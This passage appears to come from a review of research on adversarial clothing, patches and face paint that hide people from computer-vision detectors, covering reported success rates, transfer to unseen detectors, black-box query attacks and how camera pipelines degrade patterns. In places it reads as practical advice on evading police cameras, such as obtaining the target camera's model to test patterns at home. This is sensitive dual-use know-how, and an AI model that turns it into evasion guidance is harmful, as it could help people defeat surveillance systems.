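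Light seems to matter less than pose, at least in the ordinary conditions tested, which did not include a wet street at night. Xu and colleagues' shirt lost 17 points outdoors, which they attributed to changing light and other variation. Later garments lost little or nothing. The 2022 T-shirt for YOLOv2 dropped from 77% indoors to 71% outdoors, while the one for Faster R-CNN rose from 91% to 95%, and the 2023 outfit went from 86% to 85%. In a separate set of videos, *UV-Attack* reports 94% at 10 a.m., 98% at 2 p.m. and 92% at 6 p.m., with similar figures in a classroom, a home and an office.

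Success also depends on whether the failures cluster, since a tracker can use a short run of detections. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* argues that designers who optimise one frame at a time get garments that fail over a longer walk. Its simulation includes a walking figure, moving cloth of varying stiffness, and cameras that look down at 40 to 70 degrees, more like a ceiling camera than the chest-high ones in the other tests. The loss gives each frame $t$ of a walk the weight

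$$w_t=\frac{\exp(\gamma L_t)}{\sum_k \exp(\gamma L_k)}$$

where $L_t$ is the detector's confidence in that frame and $\gamma$ is 2. In a walk of two frames with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first gets 83% of the weight, so the optimiser works mainly on the moment when the wearer is most exposed.

The paper reports reliable suppression in indoor and outdoor recordings of the finished clothes. However, its "sequence-level" success rate is the average share of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, not the share of walks the wearer completes undetected. A second measure, the detector's average confidence over only the worst frames of each video, is closer to what an evader needs.

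### The 2026 result

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that clothes in their AdvTiles camouflage evaded detection more than 90% of the time from most angles in a full circle around the wearer. In the same test, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, and the success of the 2023 design by Hu and colleagues varied widely with the angle. If the result holds, AdvTiles largely solves the problem of the wearer turning, including to the side, where the 2022 T-shirt failed.

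It is hard to judge how far this result holds because the paper's main text leaves out which detector the team used in this test, its threshold, how many people wore the clothes and what camera filmed them. The missing threshold is a serious gap. The paper's photographs show three pedestrians at a time, one in each kind of camouflage.

The digital tests are better documented. Wang and colleagues placed a 3D figure in front of street scenes and used software to produce sunny, rainy, dusk and night versions. Against YOLOv5, AdvTiles succeeded in 97.5% of images and random camouflage, the control, in 12.8%. AdvTiles' success rate stayed above 95% at every horizontal angle tested, but fell from 99% to 89% as the camera rose from 5 to 30 degrees above the figure. Seen from the side, the figure in random camouflage went undetected in 49% of images, so about half of AdvTiles' 96% at that angle would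 have occurred without any optimisation. The simulation varies the view, size and light but not the pose, and *UV-Attack* found the largest losses when the pose changed.

Designs in this line of work have tended to look much weaker when other groups tested them. Thys and colleagues thought their patch worked quite well on film, but it scored 18% on a shirt when Xu and colleagues tested it. The 2023 camouflage scored 99% in its designers' digital tests, about 26% under the varied poses of *UV-Attack*, and between 20% and 77% in the simulated side and front views of Wang and colleagues. These retests changed the conditions and sometimes the detector, and each team had an interest in beating the previous one. Still, the 90% figure for AdvTiles comes from its own designers, and given these earlier results, it seems reasonable to discount it until another group has tested the clothes.

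### Cardboard celebrities

Bagley and colleagues set out to test physical patches in a way others could repeat. They object that papers often show isolated successes, and that success rates on video can't be compared fairly because nobody can keep the pose, lighting and patch position constant across recordings.

They replaced the person with six life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They mounted a flat screen in front of each cut-out to display the patch, so they could change the pattern without moving anything else. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, from up to 45 degrees to either side and from up to 20 degrees above and below. For each setting, they recorded the detector's highest score in every frame and averaged these scores. They used a black screen and a screen of random noise as controls. They tested their own patches and one by Thys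 and colleagues, all of which target YOLOv2.

The patches usually lowered the scores, but erratically. The effect tended to weaken with distance, with large spikes at some positions. The team could not fully explain these spikes, but suspected the camera and the ambient light. They had expected the patches to work best from straight ahead and steadily worse towards the sides, but the results only roughly matched this. Some patches still worked at steep angles, where the camera saw a narrow, distorted strip. The cut-outs also became harder to detect with distance in the control, when the screen was black.

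When real people held the patches and moved about, both types had partial success but usually failed when the person rotated or shifted the patch. Bagley and colleagues concluded that even patches that perform well are sensitive to lighting, the person's pose, and where the person stands relative to the camera.

This doesn't refute the results for full outfits. A screen the size of a chest print has the segment-missing problem that repeated textures are meant to solve, and a glowing screen in front of a cardboard figure differs from cloth on a body. But a flat screen never creases, so the test left out one of the main difficulties of clothing. More generally, a garment with an average success rate of 85% over a slow turn may reliably fail at certain positions, and a pedestrian will pass through some of them.

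### How far simulation can stand in for people

Sewing and filming clothes is expensive, so most comparisons between designs are digital. The best evidence on whether to trust these comparisons comes from a study of face paint. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) optimised stripes and chevrons to defeat face recognition. They first added the patterns to photographs with an image generator, then painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs from five angles and two distances.

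The best pattern reduced the average accuracy of ten face recognisers to 26% on the generated images, but only to 80% on real faces. It did poorly even against TransFace, the recogniser the team had optimised it on, which was right 50% of the time on generated images and 91% of the time on real ones. The researchers point out that their sharp, evenly lit photographs made the test harder for the paint than a street camera would.

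The patterns' ranking changed less between the two tests than the size of their effects did. In both tests, the random pattern had the least effect and the best pattern had the most. But the best pattern's lead over the runner-up shrank from 43 percentage points on generated images to less than 3 on real faces, and the order of the two reversed for three of the ten recognisers. The physical test included only three patterns, so this is fairly weak evidence that simulation can rank designs. It does suggest that a large lead in digital tests, such as that of AdvTiles over older camouflage, may be much smaller on the street. Cloth and face paint are different materials, though, and the garment studies report smaller losses. Xu and colleagues reported a loss of 17 points, and the 2023 outfit by Hu and colleagues fell from 99% to 86%.

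### Who wore the clothes

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers that tested adversarial hats, glasses, patches and shirts with human subjects, favoring papers that had received wide press coverage. One reason for the review was that several researchers had heard from activists who wanted to use adversarial patterns in dangerous situations. One paper did not state how many people took part in its physical test, and the others had between one and ten participants. The "invisibility cloak" of Wu and colleagues, which The New Yorker covered at length, was tested with one person.

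When details were missing, Albert and colleagues wrote to the researchers and learned that they had often used themselves, friends or colleagues as test subjects. The clothing studies rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, or how the garment hung. None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal ethical approval. The reviewers' main scientific objection was that such small samples can't show whether the wearer's body affects how well a garment works. They recommended including people of different sizes, shapes and mobility, especially members of the groups that police watch most.

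Reporting has improved since then. Hu and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee for both their studies, and Bagley and colleagues obtained informed consent. Some recent papers also report more than one control. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), clothes designed to fool YOLOv9 through a thermal camera succeeded in 80% of indoor frames, compared with 27% for clothes with a random pattern and 7% for ordinary clothes.

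Sample sizes have hardly grown. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) used two actors, aged 22 to 28 and 178 to 188 cm tall. *UV-Attack* used five people. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* also used five, but tested them more widely than most, in groups of two to four, from all sides and from 2 to 15 metres away. Borsukiewicz and colleagues come closest to the audit's recommendations, with 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds, but the volunteers wore paint rather than clothes.

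Body shape is the least studied of the conditions that could affect how well a garment works. The three actors in the 2023 study by Hu and colleagues were all between 175 and 178 cm tall, and the walking figure in the sequence-level simulation is a man of standard size. A shirt stretches differently over a large stomach, and a print that covers one person's torso may reach another's knees. These success rates don't measure how well the same clothes would work on an evader who is short or heavy, or who uses a wheelchair.

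## Do the patterns work on a detector the designer has never seen?

Most of the success rates so far come from tests that favour the designer, because each pattern was tested on the same detector it was tuned on. An evader on the street faces a detector that somebody else trained, perhaps on different pictures and with a different architecture. In computer tests, patterns often keep some of their effect on such a detector, and occasionally all of it. Evidence on printed cloth is much scarcer, and most of it is discouraging for ordinary cameras.

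### Why patterns transfer, and why they don't

Two detectors trained on the same pictures tend to learn the same cues. Each uses whatever in the pictures goes along with the label "person", which can include textures that mean nothing to a human as well as heads and limbs. Researchers call the fragile cues non-robust features, because small changes to an image can destroy or imitate them. If two detectors depend on the same fragile cue, a pattern that disrupts it in one will probably disrupt it in the other.

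*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a mock-up of a shop without staff, where cameras recognise the goods. Some of the patches were designed to make the detector report a product that wasn't there. A few products were easy to fake and others almost impossible, and the easy ones were largely the same for two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. These detectors work quite differently but had learned from the same product pictures, so the shared weakness probably came from the pictures.

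A pattern optimised to hide one class of object can also hide another. Wu and colleagues optimised a patch to hide buses and then pasted it on people. It reduced the AP for people from 83.3 to 16.0, while a plain grey patch reduced it to 35.8. The bus patch presumably interfered with cues that the detector uses to decide whether any object is present, and other detectors have to make that decision too.

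A pattern designed to fool one detector fails on another when the second relies on different cues, or on more of them. A detector with a different architecture may process the image at other scales, and a larger network may detect enough other signs of a person to make up for the cue that the pattern destroys. A detector trained on different pictures can also learn different cues.

The confidence threshold also matters, because a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing on every detector. Wu and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for most of the models in their physical tests.

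### A comparison with controls

Wu and colleagues ran the most informative digital comparison because they tested every pattern on every detector and included plain patches of the same size. These are some of their AP figures for detecting people. One version of Faster R-CNN looks for objects at a single image scale, and the other at several.

| Pattern on the person | Faster R-CNN, one scale | Faster R-CNN, several scales | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
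|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Designed on Faster R-CNN, one scale | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Designed on Faster R-CNN, several scales | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| Designed on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| Designed on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The pattern designed on the one-scale Faster R-CNN lowers YOLOv3's score from 81.6 to 57.6, but two thirds of that 24-point loss comes from covering the body, since plain grey alone lowers the score to 65.6. The design itself accounts for only 8 points, compared with 48 for the pattern designed on YOLOv3.

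The YOLOv2 pattern does far better. It lowers the several-scale Faster R-CNN's score from 82.2 to 21.5. Grey lowers it only to 50.0, so the design does transfer and accounts for the other 28.5 points. The pattern does slightly better than the one designed on that detector (23.5), and on YOLOv3 it does almost as well as YOLOv3's own pattern.

The choice of surrogate therefore matters a great deal, and YOLOv2 was the best surrogate overall here. A designer who had chosen the one-scale Faster R-CNN would have concluded that patterns barely transfer to YOLOv3.

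Wu and colleagues also retrained several detectors from scratch, with the same architectures and training pictures but new weights, and the patterns still worked. The YOLOv2 pattern reduced the retrained YOLOv2 to 7.5, compared with 10.7 for the original. A vendor that trains a public architecture on public pictures therefore gains little protection from keeping its weights secret.

Other groups have also found weak transfer from Faster R-CNN to YOLO. When Li and colleagues pasted a shirt pattern designed on Faster R-CNN into photographs, YOLOv3's AP fell only from 60.1 to 51.2. The same pattern reduced the AP of another detector, RetinaNet, from 60.7 to zero, so an average over their 14 detectors would be a poor guide to any one of them. Their comparison does not include a random pattern, which makes the moderate drops hard to interpret.

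Na and colleagues did test random noise for comparison. Patches they designed on Faster R-CNN hid about 50% of snacks and 55% of fruit from YOLOv5, while noise hid 34% and 39%. Patches designed directly on YOLOv5 hid up to 91% and 95%. By this measure, a little under a third of the design's advantage over noise carried over from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5. The test favoured the attacker because both detectors were trained on the same pictures. It was also entirely digital, and hiding snacks or fruit is a different task from hiding a person.

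### Larger and newer detectors

A pattern can lose most of its effect within one family of detectors. Bagley and colleagues designed patches on YOLOv2, pasted them into photographs and tested them on seven other models. Five of these were versions of YOLOv5, ranging in size from "n" (nano) to "x" (extra large). The table gives AP for a random pattern, the older patch made with the method of Thys and colleagues, and one of the team's new patches. Without a patch, AP is 100 by construction.

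| Detector | Random pattern | Older patch | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used for the design) | 92 | 25 | 22 |
| YOLOv5n | 92 | 35 | 27 |
| YOLOv5s | 94 | 33 | 38 |
| YOLOv5m | 97 | 74 | 62 |
| YOLOv5l | 86 | 75 | 68 |
| YOLOv5x | 88 | 81 | 78 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95 | 73 | 69 |
| DETR | 78 | 51 | 49 |

The older patch works almost as well on the two smallest YOLOv5 models as on YOLOv2, but it is much weaker on the medium model. On the largest model, it does only about 8 points more damage than random colours. A vendor that chose a bigger model for accuracy would therefore remove most of the patch's effect without knowing the patch existed. Small models are common where the detector has to run inside the camera, so the patch may still work on some cameras, but evaders can't tell which size of model a camera uses.

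The older patch and Wu and colleagues' best one were both designed against YOLOv2, but Faster R-CNN scores 73 against the older patch and about 21 against Wu and colleagues'. The gap is probably due in part to how much of the body each patch covered. A random pattern lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 22 points in Wu and colleagues' test and by only 5 in Bagley and colleagues', which suggests that Wu and colleagues' patch hid more of the body. The two teams also used different photographs and answer keys.

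A whole outfit might transfer better than a patch, because less of the person's ordinary clothing remains visible to the detector. Wang and colleagues optimised their camouflage on YOLOv8 and tested it in simulation on other detectors. It succeeded in 75.8% of images on YOLOv5, 63.2% on YOLO26 and 97.2% on FCOS, which predicts a box from each point of the image rather than from preset box shapes. Random camouflage succeeded in only 12.8% of images on YOLOv5, so most of the 75.8% is real transfer, but camouflage designed on YOLOv5 itself scored about 22 points higher. Wang and colleagues chose these three results as examples of good transfer and give no control figure for YOLO26 or FCOS.

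The older patch also affected DETR, the detector in the last row of the table above. It did 26 points more damage than random colours, which is less than on the small YOLOv5 models but more than on the large ones. DETR is a transformer, a kind of network that cuts the image into pieces and compares every piece with every other. One might expect a chest print to have little effect on such a network, because the wearer's head and shoes can influence how it processes the torso.

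Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, mostly show that the method for making patches, rather than a finished patch, transfers from older networks to transformers. They report success rates between 40% and 99.97% on four transformers and present this as transfer, but they optimised a separate patch for each transformer, so these are white-box results. Their clearest example of one patch working on another model is a single photograph. The models were also classifiers, which only had to decide whether a picture showed a person, and the patches were 30% to 60% of the picture's size.

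The most useful finding is that, of two transformers with the same architecture, the one first trained on a larger image collection was harder to fool. The patch made for it succeeded in 40% of images, compared with 66% for the other model's patch. If the same holds for detectors, models that vendors train on very large collections will be harder to fool. But this is only one pair of models, and each was tested with a different patch.

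Open-vocabulary detectors detect whatever a typed description names, such as "person carrying a ladder". None of the studies in this section tested a garment on one. Cools and colleagues included CLIP, a widely used model that links pictures with text, in their study's aims, but the results they report are for image-only transformers. They cite earlier work in which one patch disrupted many different systems built on the same CLIP model. Shared components of that kind would help an evader, because a pattern that defeats the component might work on every product that contains it, but none of the studies discussed here has shown this with clothing.

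### Designing on several detectors at once

The obvious remedy for an unknown target is to design the pattern on an ensemble, a group of several surrogates. Wu and colleagues did this by adding up their usual loss over all the detectors in the group:

$$L_{\text{ens}}(P)=\sum_{j} L_{\text{obj}}^{(j)}(P)$$

Here $L_{\text{obj}}^{(j)}$ is the loss calculated from the scores of detector $j$. Boxes that the pattern has already suppressed on one detector add almost nothing to the total, so the optimiser mainly lowers the scores of boxes that still score highly on another. This makes the pattern less likely to rely on a quirk of a single model.

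A pattern designed against a group of detectors has to work on all of them within the same limited area, which can make it less effective. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the pattern designed on YOLOv2 and the several-scale Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3, which neither the design nor the tuning had included, at an AP of 39.0. The pattern designed on YOLOv2 alone left it at 18.1. Even when they added YOLOv3 to the group, the new pattern left it at 29.8. On photographs from two other collections, however, the ensemble patterns were the most effective.

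Later clothing studies report more success against unseen detectors. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* covers detectors that combine an ordinary image with a thermal one, which they may merge at different stages. The researchers designed a pattern on an ensemble of models that covered different merging stages, and it succeeded more often on unseen detectors than patterns designed on one model did. The models in the ensemble differed from each other in the same way that the target detectors would. To choose such an ensemble, an evader would need to know roughly what products are on the market.

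### Testing a pattern on the target itself

A designer without access to a detector's internals may still be able to send it images and see its outputs. A query-based attack uses those outputs in place of the gradients that a designer with white-box access would calculate.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, describe one such attack. It starts with a small square of random colours at a promising place in the photograph. The computer makes several slightly altered copies of the square, submits each one to the detector, and records how far the score of the main object falls. It then updates the pattern:

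$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the pattern, $\epsilon_i$ is the random change in the $i$-th of $M$ copies, and $\eta$ is the step size. The reward $r_i$ is high if that copy lowered the score more than the others, and negative if it did worse than average. The pattern therefore moves towards the changes that helped and away from those that didn't. If the score stops falling, the program enlarges the square and continues.

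An attack counted as a success if it lowered the object's score by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below. Attacks succeeded in 77.5% of images on YOLOv5 and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer. These patches are no use as clothing because the program makes a new one for every photograph and may place it anywhere in the picture. But the results show that hiding a model's weights offers limited protection if outsiders can read its scores.

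Another approach is to copy the target detector. Na and colleagues ran a set of pictures through their target, a YOLOv5 model, and used its outputs to train a second detector, the shadow model. They then designed patches on the shadow model. These hid between 62% and 72% of products from the target, compared with 50% to 56% for the patches designed on Faster R-CNN. Some of that improvement may not come from the queries, because the shadow model was a larger YOLOv5 and so resembled the target more closely than Faster R-CNN did from the start. Na and colleagues also trained it on the same collection of pictures as the target, which a real attacker would seldom have. The right comparison would have been a YOLOv5 of the same size as the shadow model, trained without queries.

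Neither approach suits someone who wants to avoid police cameras. The attack by MohajerAnsari and colleagues needs a numerical score for every attempt, and a police system gives passers-by no score. London's face-matching system, for instance, only alerts officers to possible matches. A person who walks past without being stopped can't tell whether the software failed to detect their face, detected it but found no match, or raised an alert that an officer dismissed.

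Every physical query would also require a new printed pattern. The paper's results table gives a median of 1,079 queries per image for YOLOv5, although its text gives 49. At ten shirts a day, 1,079 queries would take more than three months, and the evader would have to make them in front of the cameras they hope to avoid. A shopper in an unstaffed shop would at least get some feedback, by seeing what the system charged for. The realistic option for an evader is to buy the same camera or extract the model from its hardware, and then test patterns at home.

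### Unseen detectors and printed patterns

A pattern works less well on a detector it wasn't designed for, and printing weakens it further, so a pattern that withstands either loss alone can fail under both. For example, a pattern might lower the wearer's score to 0.05 on the detector it targets and to 0.35 on another, when both discard boxes that score below 0.4. In a digital test, the pattern hides the wearer from both detectors. If printing and creases then raise each score by 0.1, the wearer stays hidden from the first detector at 0.15, but the second detects them at 0.45. A digital transfer test can't show whether the margin is wide enough to cover the loss from printing.

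Wu and colleagues' posters suffered a similar loss. The team took 630 pictures, including controls, of people holding printed patterns at 15 locations. The multi-scale Faster R-CNN's accuracy had collapsed in the digital test, but with posters it was the most robust detector and lost only a little accuracy. FCOS was the most vulnerable. The YOLOv2 pattern fooled it, even though the team had never designed a pattern on a detector of its type. Plain posters did not fool it, so covering the body can't fully explain the result.

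Wu and colleagues then printed the patterns on shirts and took 360 photographs of one person at ten locations. The best shirts succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 but did not transfer well to other detectors. FCOS, which the posters had easily fooled, was quite robust to the shirts. The researchers suggest this is because a patterned shirt looks more like the clothes in the training pictures than a poster does. A good result with a poster did not predict the result with clothing, even on the same unseen detector.

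Bagley and colleagues also tested their patches physically on detectors they had not designed them for, and write that the results "were not good enough to be reported". The patches transferred well to some detectors in digital tests, and the researchers blame the physical failure on extra losses between the computer and the real world. Other teams may have left similar failures out of their papers. If so, the published record makes physical transfer look easier than it is.

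*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) appears to contradict this. It extends the usual loss so that the patch not only lowers the detector's confidence but also pushes the predicted boxes away from the person and interferes with the step that merges overlapping boxes. In digital tests with eight detectors, the patch kept the AP below 45 for every pairing of design model and target. However, the paper's table and text are inconsistent about which detector in each pair was the target, and the table has no plain or random patch for comparison.

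For the physical test, Yan and colleagues printed patches 24 cm square and filmed people wearing them at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. They ran 20 trials at each of the nine combinations of distance and angle and report high success rates. They don't name the detector used in this test or the one used to design the printed patch. The two may well have been the same model, so the physical result can't count as evidence of transfer, despite the paper's title. The distances are also very short. Even at 1.5 metres, which they treat as far range, a patch fills much more of the picture than it would for most street cameras.

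Other physical tests have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues also don't name the detector they used. Li and colleagues designed their shirt to fool unseen detectors, but their physical evidence is a short scene of one man walking from a car park into a building, and they report no success rate for it. Na and colleagues' printed patches hid snacks in 69% of frames and fruit in 78%, but this test used the YOLOv5 model that the team had attacked directly. All their black-box results are digital.

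The most encouraging results for worn clothing come from two 2026 studies by overlapping teams. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* describes two coats with squares of insulation fixed inside, which appear as dark patches to a thermal camera. The layout of the squares was designed on YOLOv9 for one coat and on an ensemble for the other. The paper reports that the ensemble method transferred well to unseen detectors. These detectors included several transformers. The visible-thermal study also reports success in physical tests of its clothes on unseen detectors, with the figures in a supplement.

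These results show that a worn garment can defeat a detector its designers did not use, at least when they choose the surrogates well. Both studies concern thermal imaging, though, where the garment carries a pattern of warm and cold areas instead of a colour print. Very few studies test a real garment against an unseen detector with ordinary colour cameras. Among those discussed here, only Wu and colleagues name the unseen detectors and measure the shirts' performance on them, and they tested only one wearer.

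## How much of the pattern survives the camera?

An evader can choose neither the camera nor the detector. Most garment tests use a good camera a few metres from the wearer, whereas a street camera may hang on a pole 20 metres away and feed software that shrinks the picture before analysing it. The imaging chain is everything between the scene and the model's input, including the lens, sensor, image processing, compression and resizing. These steps mostly blur or discard fine detail, so how much of a pattern reaches the detector depends largely on its coarseness.

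### From cloth to picture file

Printing alters the pattern before a camera records it. *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* (Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues, 2025) lists colour shifts, spreading ink and small geometric distortions among the effects of printing. That study used paper, and the weave of a fabric probably softens fine edges further. To measure the colour shift on cloth, Xu and colleagues printed a palette on a T-shirt, photographed it with an iPhone X, and fitted their colour formula to 960 pairs of screen colours and photographed colours. The formula therefore also includes the phone's colour processing, so a pattern corrected with it is partly tuned to one model of phone.

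Air changes the colours next. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, model this as

$$I_d = I_0\,e^{-\beta d} + S\,(1-e^{-\beta d})$$

where $I_0$ is the colour of the cloth up close, $S$ is the colour of the sky, $d$ is the distance, and $\beta$ rises with dust and moisture in the air. With distance, every colour in the pattern drifts towards the same sky colour, so the contrast between them shrinks. Across a street on a clear day, this effect is slight.

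Many cameras have a filter in front of the sensor that deliberately blurs the image, because detail finer than the pixel grid would otherwise show up as false stripes. Each pixel then averages the light that falls on it. In most colour cameras, each pixel measures only red, green or blue light, through a colour filter. The camera estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, which especially blurs fine colour detail. The sensor also adds noise. *ISPCloak* (2026) distinguishes shot noise, which varies with the amount of light, from read noise, which does not. Both obscure more of the pattern in dim scenes, where the signal is weak.

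Motion blur increases with exposure time. Someone walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 cm during a 1/50-second exposure, so vertical stripes narrower than that largely blend together. In poor light, automatic exposure may double the exposure time, which also doubles the blur.

The camera's image processor then adjusts brightness, colour balance and contrast, removes noise and sharpens edges. Noise removal can smooth away fine texture along with the noise. Sharpening strengthens the edges that remain but can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

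### The same patch on six cameras

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, photographed the same scenes with two ordinary cameras and four phones. One person carried a printed patch and another did not. The team tested the photographs on the YOLOv5 model they had designed their own patches against. The model's detection confidence varied considerably from camera to camera for the person with the patch but stayed fairly stable for the person without one.

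To make a patch that works on any camera, they trained a neural network to imitate an image processor with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. They then alternated between two tasks. For 20 steps the optimiser improved the patch, and for the next 20 it searched for the camera settings that weakened the patch most. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung |
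|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| New patch, no simulated camera | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 |
| New patch, random camera settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| New patch, worst-case camera settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 |

Each figure comes from only 20 photographs, so a single photograph changes it by five points, and the averages are more informative. On average, the new patch succeeded in 70% of photographs without a simulated camera, 68% with random camera settings and 96% with worst-case settings. Varying the camera at random, which is how designers usually prepare for unknown conditions, therefore did not improve the average. The older patch averaged 18%, but the camera can't explain most of its weakness, since the new patch reached 70% even without a simulated camera.

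Cheng and colleagues found much smaller differences between cameras. Their patch succeeded in 74% of pictures from the phone they used for their main tests, and in 68% and 72% of those from two other phones. Neither team tested a surveillance camera.

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes an attack that depends on the camera to an extreme degree. The attack altered raw sensor data so that a model would err only after one particular image processor had converted the data. It never worked with two other processors, and it worked in fewer than 8% of cases with a third. The researchers designed it to fail with other processors, so these figures don't estimate how often an ordinary adversarial shirt would stop working on a new camera. The attack also changed the data digitally, which clothing can't do. Still, the experiment shows that different processors can turn the same raw picture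 into quite different patterns.

### Compression

Surveillance cameras usually compress their video before sending or storing it. The compressor divides a frame into small blocks, keeps the broad changes in brightness within each block, and stores the fine ones roughly or not at all. It stores later frames mainly as differences from earlier ones. A finely detailed pattern on a moving body is hard to compress this way, and at a low data rate much of it turns into smeared blocks.

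The available measurements come from single photographs, not video. When Wei and colleagues applied JPEG compression, the success rate of their best patch fell only from 96% to 93%, while those of the two weaker versions rose from 70% to 91% and from 68% to 89%. The increases are unexplained. Compression does not seem to have impaired the detection of people in general, since the AP for people without patches fell only from 85.0 to 84.7 in their digital tests. These results suggest that ordinary compression is a poor defence against patterns with large shapes. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports that its clothes still succeeded at least 70% of the time against each of eight defences, including JPEG compression.

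Phones also compress video, so the patterns on garments filmed with phones have already survived some compression. But security cameras often compress video to a much lower data rate, and none of the studies discussed here varied that rate.

### Eight pixels across the chest

Resizing can remove more than all the earlier steps together. Installers plan cameras by pixel density, the number of pixels per metre of the scene at the place of interest. The current standard, IEC 62676-4, appeared in October 2025 as part 4 of IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025). It replaced a 2014 edition that, according to Euro Security's *IEC 62676-4:2025 Sets a New Benchmark for Video Surveillance Systems* (2026), did not cover noise in low light, compression and motion blur well enough. The camera manufacturer Axis lists the new edition's seven densities in *From DORI to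 Visual Performance in IEC 62676-4:2025*. The last three columns below are calculated for a picture 3,840 pixels wide (4K) and a pattern 40 cm wide, about the size of the cardboard patch by Thys and colleagues.

| Category | Pixels per metre | Width of the scene | Pattern in the full picture | Pattern after shrinking to 640 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | 192 m | 8 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
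| Outline | 40 | 96 m | 16 pixels | 2.7 pixels |
| Discern | 80 | 48 m | 32 pixels | 5.3 pixels |
| Perceive | 125 | 30.7 m | 50 pixels | 8.3 pixels |
| Characterise | 250 | 15.4 m | 100 pixels | 17 pixels |
| Validate | 500 | 7.7 m | 200 pixels | 33 pixels |
| Scrutinise | 1,500 | 2.6 m | 600 pixels | 100 pixels |

At 125 pixels per metre, the camera covers a scene 30.7 metres wide, such as a small square. Many detectors, including the YOLOv5 in Wei and colleagues' study, take an input 640 pixels wide, so the software shrinks the picture to a sixth of its width. This reduces the density to 20.8 pixels per metre, at which a pattern 40 cm wide spans about eight pixels. Each light or dark stripe needs at least one pixel, so the pattern can show at most four light-dark cycles. Wei and colleagues designed their patches at 300 by 300 pixels, so if one were printed at that width, each pixel reaching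 the detector would average about 1,300 pixels of the design.

The person shrinks too, and an adult 1.7 metres tall is about 35 pixels high in the small picture. Michael Meissner, who led the revision of the standard, writes in *IEC 62676-4 newly released, including application guidelines* that 20 pixels per metre is enough for many video analytics programs to raise an alarm on a moving object. At that density, the software might still detect the wearer even though the print is little more than a blotch.

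Garment tests usually take place under much easier conditions. A phone with a 65-degree field of view, filming a wearer 3 metres away, captures a scene about 3.8 metres wide. In a picture 1,920 pixels wide, that gives about 500 pixels per metre, matching the "Validate" category that Meissner considers sufficient for most face recognition software. After the picture is resized to a width of 640 pixels, the 40 cm pattern is still 67 pixels wide, eight times as wide as in the picture of the square.

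Some surveillance software cuts the picture into tiles, or crops the area around something that moved, and analyses each piece at full resolution instead of shrinking the whole picture. The same patterned square would then be 50 pixels wide, with room for 25 cycles. The evader can guess the camera's distance by looking, but can't see which of these methods the software uses.

### Smoother patterns and larger shapes

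Designers can choose to leave out fine detail. In their supplement, Xu and colleagues compared three weights for the smoothness penalty. The sharpest pattern evaded YOLOv2 in 82% of digital tests but only 51% of physical ones. The smoother pattern they chose for their shirt scored 74% in digital tests and 57% in physical ones, and the smoothest scored 69% and 55%. They attribute the sharpest pattern's larger drop to the camera's failure to capture abrupt changes.

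The physical scores differ by at most six points, far less than the shirt's results varied between indoor and outdoor scenes. The gap between the digital and physical results is clearer evidence, because it narrowed from 31 points to 17 and then to 14 as the pattern became smoother. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also favours moderate smoothing, for patches that hide cars from aerial cameras. In that study, strips laid around the car worked best in digital tests, while a patch on the roof worked best outdoors. In both studies, choosing the pattern with the highest digital score would have meant printing one that did worse in physical tests.

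Smoothing doesn't prevent colours from mixing as the pattern shrinks. When a red square and a green square fall on the same pixel, the camera records a brownish colour that was in neither. Bagley and colleagues tried to avoid this by dividing the patch into single-coloured regions. At each optimisation step, a clustering algorithm regroups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and gives each group its average colour. The team worked out how to pass gradients through this grouping, so the optimiser can adjust the regions' boundaries as well as their colours. Grouping the colours only after the design was finished worked less well, leaving YOLOv2 with an AP of 31, compared with 22 and 16 for the two patches that had regions throughout the optimisation.

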